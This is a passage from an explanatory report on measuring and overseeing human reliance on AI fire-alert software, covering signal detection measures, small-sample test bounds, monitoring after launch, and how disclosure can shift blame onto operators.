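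A change to the display can improve one measure of reliance and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. A provider that reported only the overall gain would leave out that people did not override most of the wrong advice.

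Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell smoke from steam from how readily they say "smoke". Let H be the share of smoke clips that a person calls smoke, and F the share of steam clips that she calls smoke. The function z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, which is 0 for one half, positive above it and negative below it. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

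The theory's name for d′ is "sensitivity", but d′ is different from a detector's sensitivity, s. Somebody who is guessing has a d′ of 0. The response bias, c, is negative for somebody who says "smoke" readily and positive for somebody who hesitates to say it.

| | Smoke clips called smoke | Steam clips called smoke | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 45 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.92 | −0.32 |
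| Paul | 37 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.64 + 1.28 = 1.92 | +0.32 |

Ines and Paul are equally good at telling smoke from steam, but Ines is readier to say "smoke". If a missed fire is as bad as 50 needless evacuations, she does less harm on these clips, with 5 missed fires to Paul's 13. But if only 1 clip in 100 showed smoke and their error rates stayed the same, then over 10,000 clips Ines would miss 10 fires and cause 2,574 needless evacuations, while Paul would miss 26 and cause 990. The total harm would equal 3,074 needless evacuations for Ines and 2,290 for Paul. An employer that judged them on the test clips alone could therefore prefer the wrong trainee, although both might change how readily they say "smoke" once it became rare.

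Asking trainees for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so they may be more careful in the test than they would be with a real alert, which arrives with the software's verdict. The field has also not settled on these measures, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds only limited research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work. An employer should keep the full table as well as the percentages.

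A trust questionnaire could miss all of this. If Ines and Paul both rated their trust at 6 out of 7, a provider with a target of 5 would report success, even though Ines accepted 12 of the 15 wrong verdicts that contradicted her own right answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence more also reported relying on the system less, so a provider that aimed for high scores might favour operators who check less.

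### What a test with 15 people can prove

Suppose 15 supervisors take the battery-room drill and all of them find the smoke. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and the supervisors succeed or fail independently, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
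|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Fifteen successes therefore cannot show that the failure rate is within the pass mark of 5 in 100, but 60 can. A single failure among the 15 would raise the upper bound to about 28 per cent. Testing 15 people four times each is not equivalent to testing 60 people, because somebody who misunderstands the sheet may fail all four times.

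The bound on the rate of wrong responses matters because people's errors add to the software's. If the software catches 95 of 100 fires in view and 18 per cent of supervisors respond wrongly to a true alert, only about 78 of the 100 fires get the right response. A provider that has tested its response screen on 15 people cannot rule out an error rate this high, however good its detector is.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, because the tests are meant to find design problems and their causes, not to measure how often errors happen. The guidance cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tested a piece of software. Samples of 15 from this group found at least 90 per cent of the known problems and 97 per cent on average, while some samples of five found only 55 per cent.

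Small tests are good at finding common problems. A flaw that affects one supervisor in five has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but one that affects one in 50 has only a 26 per cent chance. When a flaw appears, knowing why it caused errors is often more useful than knowing how many people made them. In one of the FDA's hypothetical tests, three people started to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they said the options on the screen had confused them, as did two others who had made no error. The manufacturer redesigned the screen, and nobody made the error in the next test.

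A warehouse with six night supervisors cannot reach 60 on its own. The provider could pool drill results from several customers to estimate the failure rate, and each employer could use its own drills to find local problems, such as a battery room whose door blocks the view from the corridor.

### Checks after launch

Tests before launch cannot show what people will do after months of false alarms. ISO 14971 also covers monitoring whether risk controls work. An employer can start with the alert log, but a high override rate is not necessarily a problem. If 1 alert in 100 is real, a supervisor who overrides 99 in 100 may be acting correctly. Alerts that she closes within two seconds are more worrying, because she can hardly have looked at the picture.

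A colleague could review 60 of an operator's closed alerts, but on average fewer than one would show a real fire. Finding no mistakes would reveal little about how the operator handles fires. The employer still needs occasional drills with artificial smoke, where it knows the right answer.

The log should show who opened each cancellation and whether anybody acted on the alert afterwards. If earlier cancellations at Kenwood also went unread, such a log could have exposed the problem before armed police arrived.

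An alert log doesn't show which fires the software missed, so the employer has to record every fire that somebody finds by smell, by an ordinary detector or from scorch marks, and check whether the software raised an alert. One warehouse will have very few such fires, so the provider should collect these reports from all its customers. Suppose the customers record 20 fires in view of the cameras, and the software missed four. If the software caught 95 per cent of fires, the chance of four or more misses would be less than 2 per cent. The provider should then stop claiming "95 of 100" and look for the cause.

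Operators need to hear about any such finding that changes what they should do. Supervisors would have to search a reissued sheet for the difference, so a short note works better: "New since 3 May: the software missed a fire behind a trailer. Walk past trailers every half hour until we add a camera." If the provider changes the alert screen, it should repeat the drills that the change affects.

### Whether disclosure shifts the blame

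Suppose a fire starts behind a trailer at 04:20 and the system gives no alert. The supervisor had skipped her 04:00 round because three lorries were waiting. She had signed a sheet with a warning to walk past the trailers every hour, and her employer now produces a copy as evidence against her, although she didn't choose the cameras or the staffing.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are blamed for systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. Elish's main concern is control, but the argument also applies to disclosure, because a warning can make an operator look as though she had more control than she did.

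One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument showed them the level in the steam generator tank directly, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also let problems from a clogged pipe continue for weeks. Yet two weeks after the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

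Explanations could have a similar effect on the people subject to automated decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explaining a decision can give these people a false impression of control, which designers could exploit to escape responsibility. Lima and colleagues favour strict regulation of designers.

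Keeping operators ignorant would not protect them from blame. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed even though they lacked vital information, and better instruments might have prevented their mistake. A written warning is also evidence against the company. If the sheet says that no camera covers the area behind the trailers, it shows that the employer knew about the gap and chose to rely on an hourly walk.

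This reply works only if the supervisor can do what the sheet requires. In Elish's view, the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, had enough information to react, but automation had left them poorly prepared to use it. Elish also criticises the certification of autopilots, which can count as working correctly as long as they give the pilot the specified time to take over. If the combination of pilot and autopilot then fails, only the pilot appears to have gone wrong.

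Testing operators and software together answers part of this criticism. If drills show that supervisors skip one round in three when lorries are waiting, the employer has evidence that its plan does not work, and it should hire a second person or install a detector rather than issue another reminder. Until it does, the sheet should also name whoever accepted the risk: "The operations director has decided to rely on hourly rounds here. If you cannot make one, tell the duty manager, who must send somebody else."
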